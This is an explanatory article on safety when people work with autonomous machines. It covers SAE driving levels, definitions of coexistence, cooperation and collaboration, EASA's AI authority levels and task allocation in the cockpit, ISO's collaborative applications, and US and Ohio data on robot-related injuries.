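# Safety when people and autonomous systems work together: coexistence, cooperation, collaboration and the transfer of control

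## What is human–autonomy interaction, and where is it a safety matter?

Human–autonomy interaction is what happens between people and machines that act for some time without a person directing each action. It includes exchanging information, sharing work or space, and sometimes physical contact. Examples include a worker taking parts from a robot arm, a pilot watching an autopilot, and a pedestrian stepping around a delivery robot without knowing who runs it. The subject draws on robotics, psychology and safety engineering. Researchers often classify these interactions as coexistence, cooperation or collaboration, depending on how closely the person and machine work together.

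Human–autonomy interaction becomes a safety matter when the machine can injure or distress someone, or when somebody's safety depends on a person and a machine both doing their part. In *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, Feary and Roth draw on aviation, spaceflight and nuclear power, and credit automation with improving reliability and safety overall. They add that it also introduced new kinds of failure, and that rare events with several interacting causes are especially hard to assess in advance.

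### Automation and autonomy

Automating a function means having hardware and software perform it in place of a person. *Enough Fluff* (Kaliardos, 2022), a paper from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), treats each function as performed either by a person or by a machine. Cruise control, for example, automates keeping a set speed and leaves everything else to the driver. An aircraft has hundreds of functions, so there is no simple answer to how automated it is.

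Autonomy is harder to define. *Robotics* (2021), the vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines it as the ability to perform intended tasks, based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. The definition refers to intended tasks, so a machine's autonomy depends on the task. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, has a good deal of autonomy at cleaning a flat floor but none at climbing stairs. Under a draft revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), one likewise judges the degree of autonomy for a particular application, by the quality of the machine's decisions and its independence from people.

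The conditions matter as much as the task. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering association SAE International, points out that driverless shuttles have carried airport passengers for decades because they run on a fixed course behind barriers that keep everything else off it. A car that drives itself on an open road in the rain faces a far harder problem, even if a person must be ready to take over. SAE International uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which a manufacturer designed a driving feature to work, such as road type, weather, light, speed and geographic area.

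Some organizations want the word "autonomy" used more strictly. In its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0*, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reserves it for systems that can change their own goals or intended domain of use without outside control. EASA uses "advanced automation" for systems that only run without human intervention under specified conditions. By EASA's definition of autonomy, no airliner is autonomous, and the agency expects the move to autonomy most probably after 2050. SAE avoids the word for cars, partly because even the most advanced driving system still obeys its user's commands.

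These objections are sensible, but people still use the word. In its common, looser sense, an autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts for some period without a person directing each action. This sense is more useful for safety because a machine can injure someone without choosing its own goals.

### Who does what

Function allocation means deciding which tasks go to the person and which to the machine. Early researchers listed what "machines are better at" and what "man is better at", and engineers still repeat the rule of thumb to automate whatever is dull, dangerous or dirty. Kaliardos is critical of such rules because people and machines can divide work in an almost endless number of ways, and a list cannot capture the trade-offs among them for a given aircraft, crew and route.

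A finer method, which Kaliardos also describes, splits a job into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A blind-spot warning lamp in a car covers the first two and leaves the rest to the driver. Automatic emergency braking covers all four, but only for a moment.

In supervisory control, a person sets a machine's goals, watches it and steps in when necessary, while the machine does the moment-to-moment work. An example is a pilot who enters a heading and altitude and lets the autopilot follow them. Kaliardos warns that the term can cover almost anything between direct control and waiting for an alarm, so it is of little use to a designer until someone specifies what the supervisor watches and when the supervisor can act.

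Supervision also separates authority from responsibility, a distinction that Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer at Penn State University, drew in a talk reported by Aerospace America (2026). Under US rules, a pilot can delegate authority to an automated system and revoke it, but stays responsible for the safety of the flight. The pilot therefore answers for the machine's decisions and has to catch its rare mistakes by watching, a job people do poorly.

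### The levels of driving automation

For cars, SAE has turned the division of work into six levels.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver and system: the system does one of the two | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial | System | Driver | Driver |
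| 3, conditional | System | System | A person who must stay ready |
| 4, high | System | System | System |
| 5, full | System | System | System, on any road and in any conditions a typical driver could manage |

The middle rows matter most for safety. At Level 2 the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must watch the road the whole time. PAVE's public-education handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) tells owners in its chart that they are driving "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering".

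At Level 3 the system monitors the road, and the person may look away. The person must still respond to a takeover request, the car's signal to resume driving, and notice an obvious mechanical fault, such as a broken suspension part, even if the car gives no warning.

At Level 4 nobody in the car has to watch or respond. SAE gives the example of a motorway feature whose user is asleep when the motorway ends. The car alerts the user and, if there is no response, performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder and switching on its hazard lamps. Sleeping at Level 3 would be misuse, and SAE would still count the sleeper as the person who is supposed to take over.

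Each SAE level applies to a single feature, so one car may offer Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 motorway assistance and Level 4 parking. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE says that no set of tests could conclusively verify it. A higher level does not indicate greater safety. The scheme is also coarse. It has six levels, while Kaliardos gets 24 functional states from a rough breakdown of driving, before deciding which go to the person and which to the machine.

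### The people involved

The SAE levels concern the car's users. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020) lists three groups of people in and around an automated car: its occupants, the drivers of other vehicles, and pedestrians and cyclists. Across all kinds of machine, it helps to separate five roles, because people in each role differ in what they know, what they have agreed to and what they can do when something goes wrong.

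An operator starts, monitors and stops the machine and can change its settings. Operators usually have training, knew when they took the job that they would be working with the machine, and have a stop button within reach. A supervisor may have the same training and formal authority, but often sits further away and may be watching several machines. Supervisors rely mostly on the display for information, and they cannot use their authority to intervene if they have not noticed the problem.

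A co-worker shares the space or the task with the robot but is not in charge of it. Someone who has packed boxes next to a robot arm for a year knows well how it usually moves, but probably had no say in whether it was installed. Working beside it as part of a paid job is only a limited form of consent.

Passengers choose the trip but little else. They seldom know how the system works, and their power to stop it is limited. SAE allows a Level 4 system to delay a disengagement that a user has requested, because handing over at once might be more dangerous than carrying on. Bystanders are in the weakest position. They have had no training and were not asked for their consent, and usually they can only get out of the way, if they have seen the machine and can move quickly.

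A designer can therefore rely, within reason, on training and procedures to protect an operator, but the machine has to be safe for a bystander without the bystander's help. One person can also change roles quickly. Within half an hour, a car owner may be a driver on the way to the motorway, a standby driver on it and a passenger in the car park, and may lose track of which role applies.

### Hazard, harm and risk

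Safety engineers use the words harm, hazard and risk in a narrow sense. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the draft revision of its general standard on machine design, defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health", a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the harm's probability and severity. A heavy arm swinging inside a locked cage is a hazard. A hazardous situation arises when somebody walks into the cage, because that person is then exposed to the hazard.

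Suppose a robot arm at a packing station can hurt its operator in two ways (the figures are invented). The gripper pinches a finger once in ten working years, and the injury costs two days off work. The arm strikes the operator's head once in a thousand working years, at a cost of 200 days. Multiplying probability by severity gives

- pinched finger: 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 lost days a year
- blow to the head: 0.001 × 200 = 0.2 lost days a year

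On this measure the two risks are equal. Many people would still worry more about the blow to the head, and ISO's definition allows for that, because a "combination" need not be a product. If an engineer slows the arm so that a blow to the head happens once in 10,000 years and results in 50 lost days, the risk falls to 0.0001 × 50 = 0.005 days a year. The arm is still a hazard, and the risk that remains is called the residual risk.

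ISO requires designers to first design out the danger, then put guards or protective devices around what remains, and then inform the user. Informing the user does not help a bystander, who will never see the manual.

The definition of harm is slightly too narrow for some cases where people and robots meet. A worker who dreads the machine at the next bench suffers from that dread, whether or not a doctor would call it damage to health. Psychological harm, in the wider sense, includes distress and strain as well as mental injury, and it can occur without physical contact.

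### What force ISO and EASA documents have

ISO is a worldwide federation of national standards bodies. Its standards are voluntary, but they matter more when a law relies on them. In the European Union, machinery law sets mandatory health and safety requirements in general terms, and EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/1230/EU* explains that European "harmonised" standards supply most of the technical detail. Manufacturers need not follow those standards, but those that do get what Intertek (2026), a testing company, describes as a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities initially assume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The current machinery regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027.

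According to *FAQ n.19117* from the regulator EASA, the implementing rules that the European Commission adopts are binding on everyone they cover, but EASA's own certification specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material are not. An airline or manufacturer can propose another way of meeting a rule if it provides evidence that the alternative works. However, a certification specification becomes binding on an applicant once it forms part of the agreed basis for that applicant's certificate.

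EASA's papers on artificial intelligence have even less force. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released the third issue of its AI concept paper as a proposal for comment. The paper uses EASA's own scale, whose numbers do not match SAE's. In a summary of the scale for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) said that at Level 2 people and AI cooperate or collaborate, and the AI makes decisions or takes actions under human oversight.

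### Five settings

**A factory arm** is the oldest case. An arm that repeats a fixed path is highly automated but has hardly any autonomy. One that finds parts with a camera and slows down when somebody approaches has more autonomy. The arm can strike operators, maintenance staff and co-workers or crush them against a fixture, and the tool at its end may be sharp or hot.

**A warehouse humanoid.** A humanoid robot has a body, head and limbs and moves like a person. In a warehouse, it works among pickers, cleaners and occasional visitors, and it can bump into them, trap their fingers, drop a load on them or fall over. Cutting the power makes most factory arms safer, but a two-legged robot that loses power may fall on someone beside it.

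Nearly everyone exposed to a pavement delivery robot is a bystander, including small children and people who cannot see it or step aside. The robot is usually light and slow, so the more likely injuries come from tripping or a knock to the legs. It can also do harm without touching anyone, for instance by blocking a dropped kerb and leaving a wheelchair user in the road.

An automated car puts all three of Kress-Gazit and colleagues' groups at risk of a crash, which may happen because the system failed to detect something or because a person did not take over in time. "Never collide" is not a sufficient rule for such a car, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues show with the example of joining a motorway. The safest course is to wait until no other vehicle is near, but on a busy road the car might then never join.

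On an **airliner**, two trained pilots supervise the automation on behalf of passengers who cannot intervene and people on the ground who do not know the aircraft is there. The danger is a crash after a system fails, or after the pilots misread what a working system is doing. Accident reports show only part of the pilots' contribution to safety. According to Pritchett, roughly 20 per cent of normal commercial flights have a technical malfunction, which the crew typically handles as routine work.

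## What separates coexistence, cooperation and collaboration?

In coexistence, a person and an autonomous system are near each other but have separate tasks and goals. In cooperation, they contribute to one piece of work, with tasks divided in advance. In collaboration, they pursue a shared goal and adjust to each other as they go.

Few authors dispute the definition of coexistence, but robotics researchers, workplace regulators and aviation authorities have drawn the line between cooperation and collaboration in different places. The word "collaborative" is therefore ambiguous, and people cannot judge how dangerous a robot is from that label alone.

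### Four tests

Schmidtler and colleagues (2015) sorted industrial work with robots by whether the person and the robot share a workspace, work at the same time, have the same aim, and touch. Onnasch and Roesler (2020) summarise the scheme in *A Taxonomy to Structure and Analyze Human–Robot Interaction*, writing that closeness and dependence increase from coexistence to cooperation to collaboration.

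| Level | Shared space | Shared time | Shared goal | Physical contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cooperation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Collaboration | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes (disputed) |

A person and a machine share a space only if both can reach the same spot. Otherwise, everyone in a factory would coexist with every robot in it. A robot arm behind a locked fence does not coexist with anyone until a technician opens the gate. The person and the machine must also share the space at the same time, which excludes a robot that uses a workbench only at night, after the person has left.

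The goal test is the most ambiguous, because the answer depends on how broadly the goal is described. Everyone in a car plant shares the goal of producing cars, so the test is useful only if "goal" means a particular piece of work, such as one door or one gearbox.

Contact here means intended contact. A robot can hit someone by accident at any of the three levels, and an accidental collision during coexistence does not make it collaboration.

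### One assembly job at each level

Suppose a worker assembles water pumps at a bench. Each pump has a heavy metal housing, a rubber seal, a cover and six screws.

In coexistence, the worker builds the pump alone while a robot arm beside the bench stacks cartons of a different product. Their reaches overlap at one corner. If the arm breaks down, the worker carries on and may not notice. The likely accident is that the arm hits the worker as they lean across that corner to pick up a dropped screw.

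In cooperation, the robot lifts the housing into a clamp and withdraws, the worker fits the seal and the cover, and the robot comes back to drive the screws. Both follow a fixed sequence that an engineer wrote in advance. Timing is now a hazard, because the screwdriver may already be coming down when the worker reaches back in to straighten a crooked seal.

In collaboration, the robot holds the housing in the air and the worker pushes it round to the side they need to work on. The arm moves when pushed and holds its position when the push ends. The worker's hands are on the part nearly all the time, so the robot cannot stop whenever it touches someone. It has to distinguish a deliberate push from a trapped hand, and it must not let the housing sag onto the worker's fingers.

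In another version of the task, the housing is back in the clamp, and the robot uses a camera to see which screws the worker has driven, then drives one on the opposite side. If the worker slows down, the robot drives more of the screws. The worker and the robot never touch. By Schmidtler and colleagues' criteria this is cooperation, even though the two adjust to each other throughout. Many people would call it collaboration, as several researchers do.

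### Does collaboration need contact?

In the table, cooperation and collaboration differ only on the contact test, so anyone who drops that test needs another way to separate them. Onnasch and Roesler use dependence and finer-grained goals.

In Onnasch and Roesler's taxonomy, a cooperator shares an overall goal with the robot, but their tasks are strictly divided, so neither directly depends on what the other is doing. Their example is a worker and a pick-and-place robot on the same assembly line. A collaborator also shares the smaller goals along the way and depends on the robot's actions. In their example, an industrial robot holds and rotates a heavy workpiece while a person works on it continuously. A bystander shares only the space, like a hospital visitor who meets a robot carrying laundry. They point out that even the visitor needs some idea of what the robot will do next, because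 the two must briefly coordinate to avoid a collision.

Onnasch and Roesler record physical proximity separately from the person's role, in categories that run from no proximity through avoiding, passing and approaching to touching and prolonged contact. Touching the robot is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for being a collaborator. A worker wearing a powered exoskeleton, a motorised frame that helps carry loads, is in constant contact with the machine and shares its goal. This would count as collaboration under Schmidtler and colleagues' tests, but Onnasch and Roesler class the wearer as an operator because the wearer controls the machine.

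That classification depends on rank, which is not part of the four tests. Onnasch and Roesler's collaborator has the same rank as the robot and no managerial responsibility for it. The person steering a bomb-disposal robot shares all its goals, large and small, and could not do the job without it, but is still an operator because the person directs the robot. Rank is a defensible way to describe a team but an odd criterion for safety. Most people would want the worker at the pump bench to be able to stop the arm, and a stop button should not disqualify the worker as a collaborator.

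The contact requirement is still in use. Brauner, Glawe and Ziefle (2026), in *Media Framing Moderates Risk-Benefit Perceptions and Value Tradeoffs in Human-Robot Collaboration*, follow Schmidtler and colleagues in writing that collaboration "inherently requires physical contact between humans and robots". They also describe collaborative robots, or "cobots", as machines that share spaces with people and perform interdependent tasks. The camera-guided screwdriver would fit that description but would not meet the contact requirement.

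Safe Work NSW, the workplace safety regulator in the Australian state of New South Wales, treats cooperation as taking turns. The worker and the robot use the same space for the same job, but one waits while the other is in it. This changes the "shared time" column, because cooperating parties work at the same time in Schmidtler and colleagues' scheme. With turn-taking, they are on shift together but should never be in the shared space together, so the robot should not move while a worker's hand is in the clamp.

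These disputes would matter less if researchers described their set-ups fully. Onnasch and Roesler built their taxonomy because researchers often don't, and studies that look alike can then give opposite results. Kuz and colleagues, using a simulated industrial arm, found that people predict a robot's actions more easily when it moves in a human-like way. Riek and colleagues, using a humanoid torso and a different task, found that people identify actions faster when the movement is machine-like. Each result might be right for the robot used. A designer who assumed that one of them applied to all robots could make an arm harder to predict, and so harder to avoid.

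For safety purposes, it seems best to define collaboration by mutual adjustment and to ask about contact separately, because the two require different precautions. Precautions for contact depend on how much force a body can bear, while those for mutual adjustment depend on what happens when the person or the machine misreads the other.

### Levels as layers of control

De Luca and Flacco (2012) designed a robot controller with nested layers, in which safety is innermost, coexistence surrounds it, and collaboration is outermost. The three-level table, by contrast, seems to place a robot at one level or another.

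The safety layer deals with collisions that have already begun. The controller compares the arm's actual behaviour with what its model predicts, and treats an unexplained difference as a sign that something has pushed on the arm. The controller can then stop the arm or move it away. The coexistence layer tries to prevent collisions by using a depth camera to follow people in the workspace and steering the arm around them. The collaboration layer sits on top of both. Collaboration may involve deliberate contact and an exchange of forces, or it may be contactless, with the person guiding the robot by gesture or voice. Under Schmidtler and colleagues' tests, De Luca and Flacco's contactless collaboration would count only as cooperation.

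The order matters because a higher layer must not switch off a lower one. While the worker pushes the pump housing round with one hand, the robot must still keep its elbow away from the worker's head. The worker is collaborating with the gripper and coexisting with the rest of the robot. Because the layers are nested, a robot that can no longer infer what the person wants can stop collaborating and go back to keeping clear.

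Even with a layered controller, the hardest problem remains recognising when contact is intended. A worker who shoves the arm away in alarm and one who pushes it to the next position may apply similar forces. A clear signal to begin collaborating, such as an agreed gesture, helps, but the worker has to remember to give it and the robot has to recognise it.

### Cooperation and collaboration in the cockpit

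Aviation uses the same words, but its main concerns are how decisions and actions are divided between the pilot and the autopilot, and whether each has information about what the other is doing. Physical contact is rarely an issue, because an autopilot has no moving arm that could hit the pilot.

In Issue 02 of its AI concept paper, published in March 2024, EASA classifies AI systems by how much authority they have relative to the end user, such as a pilot or an air traffic controller.

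| EASA level | Who decides | Who acts | The person's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | Person | Person | Uses the system's information |
| 1B, help in choosing a decision or action | Person | Person | Uses the system's advice |
| 2A, cooperation | Person, or the system under direction | System can act automatically | Full oversight and power to override |
| 2B, collaboration | Person, or the system under direction | System can act automatically | Full oversight and power to override |
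| 3A, advanced automation with a human safeguard | System | System | Monitors remotely |
| 3B, advanced automation without supervision | System | System | Not involved |

A machine moves from Level 1 to Level 2 when it can carry out an action itself. At Level 3 it has full authority to decide and act. EASA regards accountability at Levels 1 and 2 as unchanged from current practice, but expects it to need rethinking at Level 3.

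Levels 2A (cooperation) and 2B (collaboration) look the same in most of the table, but they differ in goals, division of tasks and communication. In cooperation, the system helps the user accomplish the user's own goal. The user directs the system, which follows a predefined division of tasks and reports its decisions and actions. They don't need a shared understanding of the situation. In collaboration, the user and the system work jointly towards a shared goal. They must be able to share situation awareness, meaning an up-to-date grasp of what is happening, and to change their strategy and division of tasks in real time. EASA says communication is "paramount" for collaboration but not for cooperation.

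EASA adds that an AI system has a "situation representation" rather than real situation awareness, and that the agency uses the human term for ease of reading. Two matching representations amount to less than two pilots understanding each other. The shared goal is also predefined, so a Level 2B system does not choose its own purposes and is not autonomous in the sense EASA uses elsewhere.

A pilot at EASA's Level 2B would not be a collaborator by Onnasch and Roesler's definition, under which a collaborator has no managerial responsibility. The pilot keeps full oversight, can override the machine and remains accountable for the operation. EASA has good reason to insist on a person in charge of an aircraft, but because the definitions differ, a finding about "collaboration" between equals at an assembly bench may not carry over to a cockpit.

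### Sharing out the tasks of a descent

EASA illustrates Level 2B with a descent, a high-level task within the goal of managing the flight profile. The AI system is responsible for speed, including the throttles and airbrakes, and the pilot does not interfere with the throttles. The pilot is responsible for the aircraft's attitude, meaning which way it points and tilts, and for trim, the adjustment that holds that attitude without constant pressure on the controls.

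Under EASA's rules for this kind of sharing, each task should be discrete and complete. Either party may hold several tasks at once, and a task may pass from one to the other, but they may not both hold the same task at the same time. The last rule prevents the common problem of two parties working the same control against each other.

Even when the tasks are divided, the pilot's task and the AI system's task disturb each other, whether or not either party touches the other's controls. If the pilot lowers the nose, the aircraft tends to speed up, and the AI system must respond with less thrust or more airbrake. This is a good reason for EASA's emphasis on communication, because an AI system that knows the pilot is about to steepen the descent can prepare for it.

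EASA also defines the **allocation scheme**, which is all the tasks that could go to either the user or the AI system, and the **allocation pattern**, which is the set of tasks assigned to the AI system at a particular moment. In EASA's example, the scheme for a system that manages altitude might include moving the horizontal control surfaces, extending or retracting the flaps, setting a reference altitude and engaging the autopilot, and setting thrust. The system has no access to anything unrelated to altitude. During cruise, its pattern may include only monitoring and managing speed. In the initial climb, the pattern may also include flaps, ailerons, thrust and attitude.

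A little notation makes the distinction precise. Let *S* be the scheme and *P(t)* the pattern at time *t*. Then

- *P(t)* is always a subset of *S*: the AI system can never hold a task outside the scheme
- the user holds the rest of *S* at time *t*
- at Levels 2A and 2B alike, *S* stays fixed
- at Level 2A, someone has settled the pattern in advance; at Level 2B, the user and the system can change it as they go

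A change of pattern therefore does not by itself make a system collaborative. If the designers specified before the flight that the system takes over the flaps in the climb and gives them back in the cruise, the pattern changes but is still predefined, so this is cooperation. The descent counts as collaboration only if the pilot and the system could rearrange their tasks on the way down, for instance by giving the pilot control of speed when the weather turns rough.

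The fixed scheme helps a certifier because it limits what the machine can ever do. The changing pattern of assignments within it is harder to test. If each of ten tasks can go to either the person or the machine, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns, even before considering the order of the tasks. Many will be impractical or forbidden, but a designer has to show which ones.

### What EASA proposed in 2025 and 2026

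EASA began to turn these ideas into rules on 10 November 2025, when it published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. The notice contains proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications prepare the industry for requirements on Level 1 assistance and Level 2 teaming, and EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to carry the general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. EASA's terms of reference for the work list the regulations on aircrew, air traffic controllers' licences, aerodromes and drone traffic, among others.

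The proposal does not cover every Level 1 or Level 2 system. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary by the drone-training company 120magl, lists several exclusions, including systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service.

Issue 02 of the concept paper gave guidance only on machine learning at Levels 1 and 2. According to EASA, Proposed Issue 03 also explores Level 3, where the end user may be remote or absent during the operation, and covers reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicitly stated knowledge). EASA accepted comments until 12 August 2026.

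EASA's current scale also has a Level 0, for AI that gathers and analyses information without dealing directly with an end user or feeding into a decision. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's guide to the new issue, places the boundary between Levels 0 and 1 at direct contact with a user. According to the guide, cooperation still means that the AI helps with the user's goal, and collaboration still means that the AI and the user share a goal. The larger change is at Level 3, which now has two kinds of oversight. In remote oversight, a person intervenes when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent system does the monitoring in place of a person.

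Delegated oversight fits the idea of human–machine interaction only loosely. If one machine supervises another with no human operator present, the only people left are passengers and bystanders, who merely coexist with both machines.

### Why ISO calls an application collaborative

ISO 10218-2:2025, the revised standard for industrial robot applications and the cells that house them, uses the term "collaborative application" rather than "collaborative robot". Manufacturers had sold "collaborative robots" for years, and a buyer could easily take the label to mean that the robot was safe to stand beside.

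A robot arm is not useful until somebody adds a gripper or tool, gives it parts to handle, programs its path and places it among tables and fixtures. Any of these steps can make a gentle arm dangerous. If the pump-bench robot is fitted with a knife, limiting its force to what a fingertip can bear will not protect the fingertip. If the robot is next to a steel post, a slow push that a worker could otherwise have stepped away from may trap the worker's head against it.

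A large arm with no built-in force limits can also be part of a collaborative application if scanners detect people and the arm stops before anyone can reach it. The safety assessment therefore has to cover the whole arrangement, including what the worker is likely to do. The change of terms also assigns responsibility more sensibly, because the arm's manufacturer cannot know what an installer will later attach to it.

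ISO uses the term "collaborative" differently from the researchers. Under the ISO standard, an application in which the robot arm stops whenever a worker enters its space can qualify as collaborative, but Safe Work NSW would class it as cooperation because the worker and the arm take turns.

### How common is each level?

There are good counts of robots but no comparable count of how closely people work with them. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, put collaborative robots at about a tenth of the roughly 541,000 industrial robots installed worldwide in 2023. That figure includes any robot sold as collaborative, whether the buyer puts it behind a fence, has it stack cartons in a corner, or gives it half of a shared task.

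Surveys could fill the gap if they asked workers how they interact with robots. Brauner and colleagues surveyed 1,150 people, a sample meant to represent the German working population. They asked participants whether they interacted with robots in their jobs, yes or no. That was enough for their purpose, but it groups a worker who walks past a robot every morning with one who handles parts with it all day. Published experiments often lack the relevant information too, as Onnasch and Roesler found when they applied their categories to existing research.

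Without such figures, researchers cannot compare accident rates between levels. If investigators found twice as many injuries in cooperation as in collaboration, this might only mean that more people cooperate with robots than collaborate with them.

### Does a higher level mean higher risk?

When the machine and its motion stay the same, risk generally rises from coexistence to collaboration, because the person gets closer to the machine and spends longer within its reach. For example, a robot arm that swings at full speed is more likely to hit a worker whose hands are in its workspace all day than one who walks past twice.

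The ordering does not hold between different machines. A pedestrian on a pavement only coexists with the automated cars in the road. They share no goal or task, and if all goes well they never touch. Yet the car can kill the pedestrian, while a worker may guide a light robot arm by hand for years without a bruise.

The energy of motion, *E* = ½*mv*², gives a sense of the gap. For a car of 1,500 kg at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second) and an arm with 5 kg of moving mass at 0.25 metres per second,

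- car: ½ × 1,500 × 13.9² ≈ 145,000 joules
- arm: ½ × 5 × 0.25² ≈ 0.16 joules

The car carries nearly a million times as much energy as the arm. Injury also depends on where the blow lands, how sharp the object is and whether the person can move away, but no plausible adjustment for these factors would make the arm more dangerous than the car in a direct hit.

The order can reverse even with a single arm if the designer adjusts its speed to the level of interaction. An engineer who expects people to keep their distance may let the arm run at 1 metre per second, where it carries 2.5 joules. For hand-guided work, the engineer may slow it to 0.25 metres per second, which cuts the energy to a sixteenth. Contact is then far more frequent but far milder, and whether total risk rises or falls depends on both changes.

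EASA likewise grades an AI system's criticality separately from its level, assigning an assurance level based on how much harm a failure could do. A Level 1 system that only advises a pilot where the runway is in fog could kill people if it is wrong, while a Level 2B system that shares the work of planning cabin lighting could fail completely without hurting anyone. In Issue 02, the agency said it would initially accept no machine-learning component at either of the two most demanding assurance levels for airborne equipment, regardless of where the system fell on the scale from assistance to collaboration.

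People's own sense of the danger cannot reliably replace such an assessment. Brauner and colleagues gave each participant a favourable or an unfavourable mock newspaper item about cobots, consisting of a headline and three to five sentences. The version participants read influenced how risky and how valuable they judged human–robot collaboration to be, although a news item does not change the physical danger a robot poses.

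Knowing the level still helps, because it indicates what kind of mistake to expect. In coexistence, the main danger is that the person or the machine fails to detect the other, and stopping the machine is often a good remedy. In cooperation, problems tend to occur at handovers, when one party starts before the other has finished. Collaboration adds the danger that the person and the machine act on different assumptions about their shared task, and stopping may cause harm because the person is relying on the machine to do its part.

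In EASA's descent example, this could happen without any mechanical fault. The rule that two parties may not hold the same task prevents the pilot and the AI system from both trying to control the throttles. But the rule alone does not ensure that someone is managing the speed. If the AI system hands speed control back and the pilot misses the message, nobody manages it for a while.

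## What physical injuries have robots and automated machines caused?

Robots have mostly injured factory workers. Cuts, bruises and sprains are common, while broken bones and lost fingers are rarer. In the United States, researchers have counted one or two deaths a year. Most involved ordinary industrial robots, often while someone was repairing or unjamming the machine. Driverless car crashes are recorded separately and measured better, because the cars' operators count miles as well as crashes.

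### How a machine injures someone

The simplest mechanism of injury is impact, in which a moving part hits a person. If the person is free to move, the blow pushes them away, which limits the force.

Crushing is usually worse because the body is trapped between the machine and something that does not give way, and the motor may keep pushing. In July 1984, a hydraulic robot at a die-casting company fatally pinned an operator against a "safety pole". The operator had 15 years' experience and was reputed to be one of the best at working with the plant's two robots, according to *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986).

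Entanglement happens when a turning shaft or drive belt catches a sleeve, a glove or hair and pulls the person in. Injury statistics often group entanglement with crushing.

Some injuries depend more on what the robot carries than on the robot itself. A welding torch can burn someone, a blade can cut them, and a heavy casting can break a foot if the gripper drops it. The robot can also fall on someone.

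Robots can cause strain injuries without hitting anyone. A worker who feeds parts to a robot may repeat the same reach all day, at a pace the machine sets, and eventually injure a shoulder or wrist.

### Deaths at work

The first well-known death caused by a robot occurred in 1979, when an arm that retrieved parts at a Ford casting plant struck and killed a worker. The arm kept working, and nobody found the worker for another 30 minutes, according to Layne's *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023). However, Sanderson and colleagues called a 1984 death the first "publicly documented" one in the United States, so the early record is uncertain.

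Layne, of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), found 41 deaths involving robots in 26 years of records from a national census of fatal work injuries. He searched the census for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "driverless", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. Of the 41 deaths, 34 involved stationary robots and seven mobile ones. In 32 cases, the robot hit or trapped the person while moving under its own power.

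The descriptions included the type of robot in 30 cases. Robots serving die-casting and injection-moulding machines accounted for six deaths, robotic forklifts and welding robots for four each, and presses for three. Layne judged that most of the cases involved traditional industrial robots.

At least 24 of the 41 deaths happened during maintenance. Seventeen descriptions specified the work, and in 12 of them the victim was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Such work takes people past the guards that normally protect them. A robot that has stopped because of a blocked sensor or a jammed part may look safe, but it may still have power and can restart as soon as the blockage is gone. In one case, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it restarted and crushed them. For traditional robots, Layne mainly recommends keeping people out of the guarded area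 and, for non-routine work, shutting off all power and locking the switch so that nobody can restore it by mistake.

The number of deaths barely changed over the period, at seven to nine in each block of about five years, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. If American factories followed a similar trend, deaths per robot fell considerably. Layne could not calculate the risk per worker because he had no figures for how many people worked near robots or for how long.

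### Injuries short of death

US employers must report a work injury to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, if it leads to a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye. In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Sener and Chen (2024) found 77 robot accidents in these reports from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots caused 54 of the accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet. Pinching and pinning were among the most frequent ways stationary robots injured people, according to *A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration*, which uses the OSHA findings in a severity scale for engineers.

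The newest large study also covers milder injuries. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) identified 1,076 claims to the state's insurance system for injured workers. About 85 per cent were medical-only claims, in which the worker missed no more than seven days. Open wounds and bruises were the most common diagnoses. Fewer than five of the 1,516 diagnoses were amputations, which are prominent in the OSHA reports. OSHA's reporting rule selects for amputations, so its reports do not represent the typical robot injury well.

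| What happened | Share of Ohio claims | Share of cost | Average cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with objects and equipment | 57.9% | 41.3% | $5,503 |
| Overexertion and bodily reaction | 20.6% | 27.1% | $10,121 |
| Falls, slips and trips | 10.6% | 29.5% | $21,498 |
| Exposure to harmful substances or environments | 8.6% | 0.9% | $782 |
| Everything else | 2.2% | 1.3% | – |

Contact accounts for just over half the claims and less than half the cost. The falls in the table are falls by people, not robots. Six workers whom the insurer classed as permanently unable to work account for about half of all costs.

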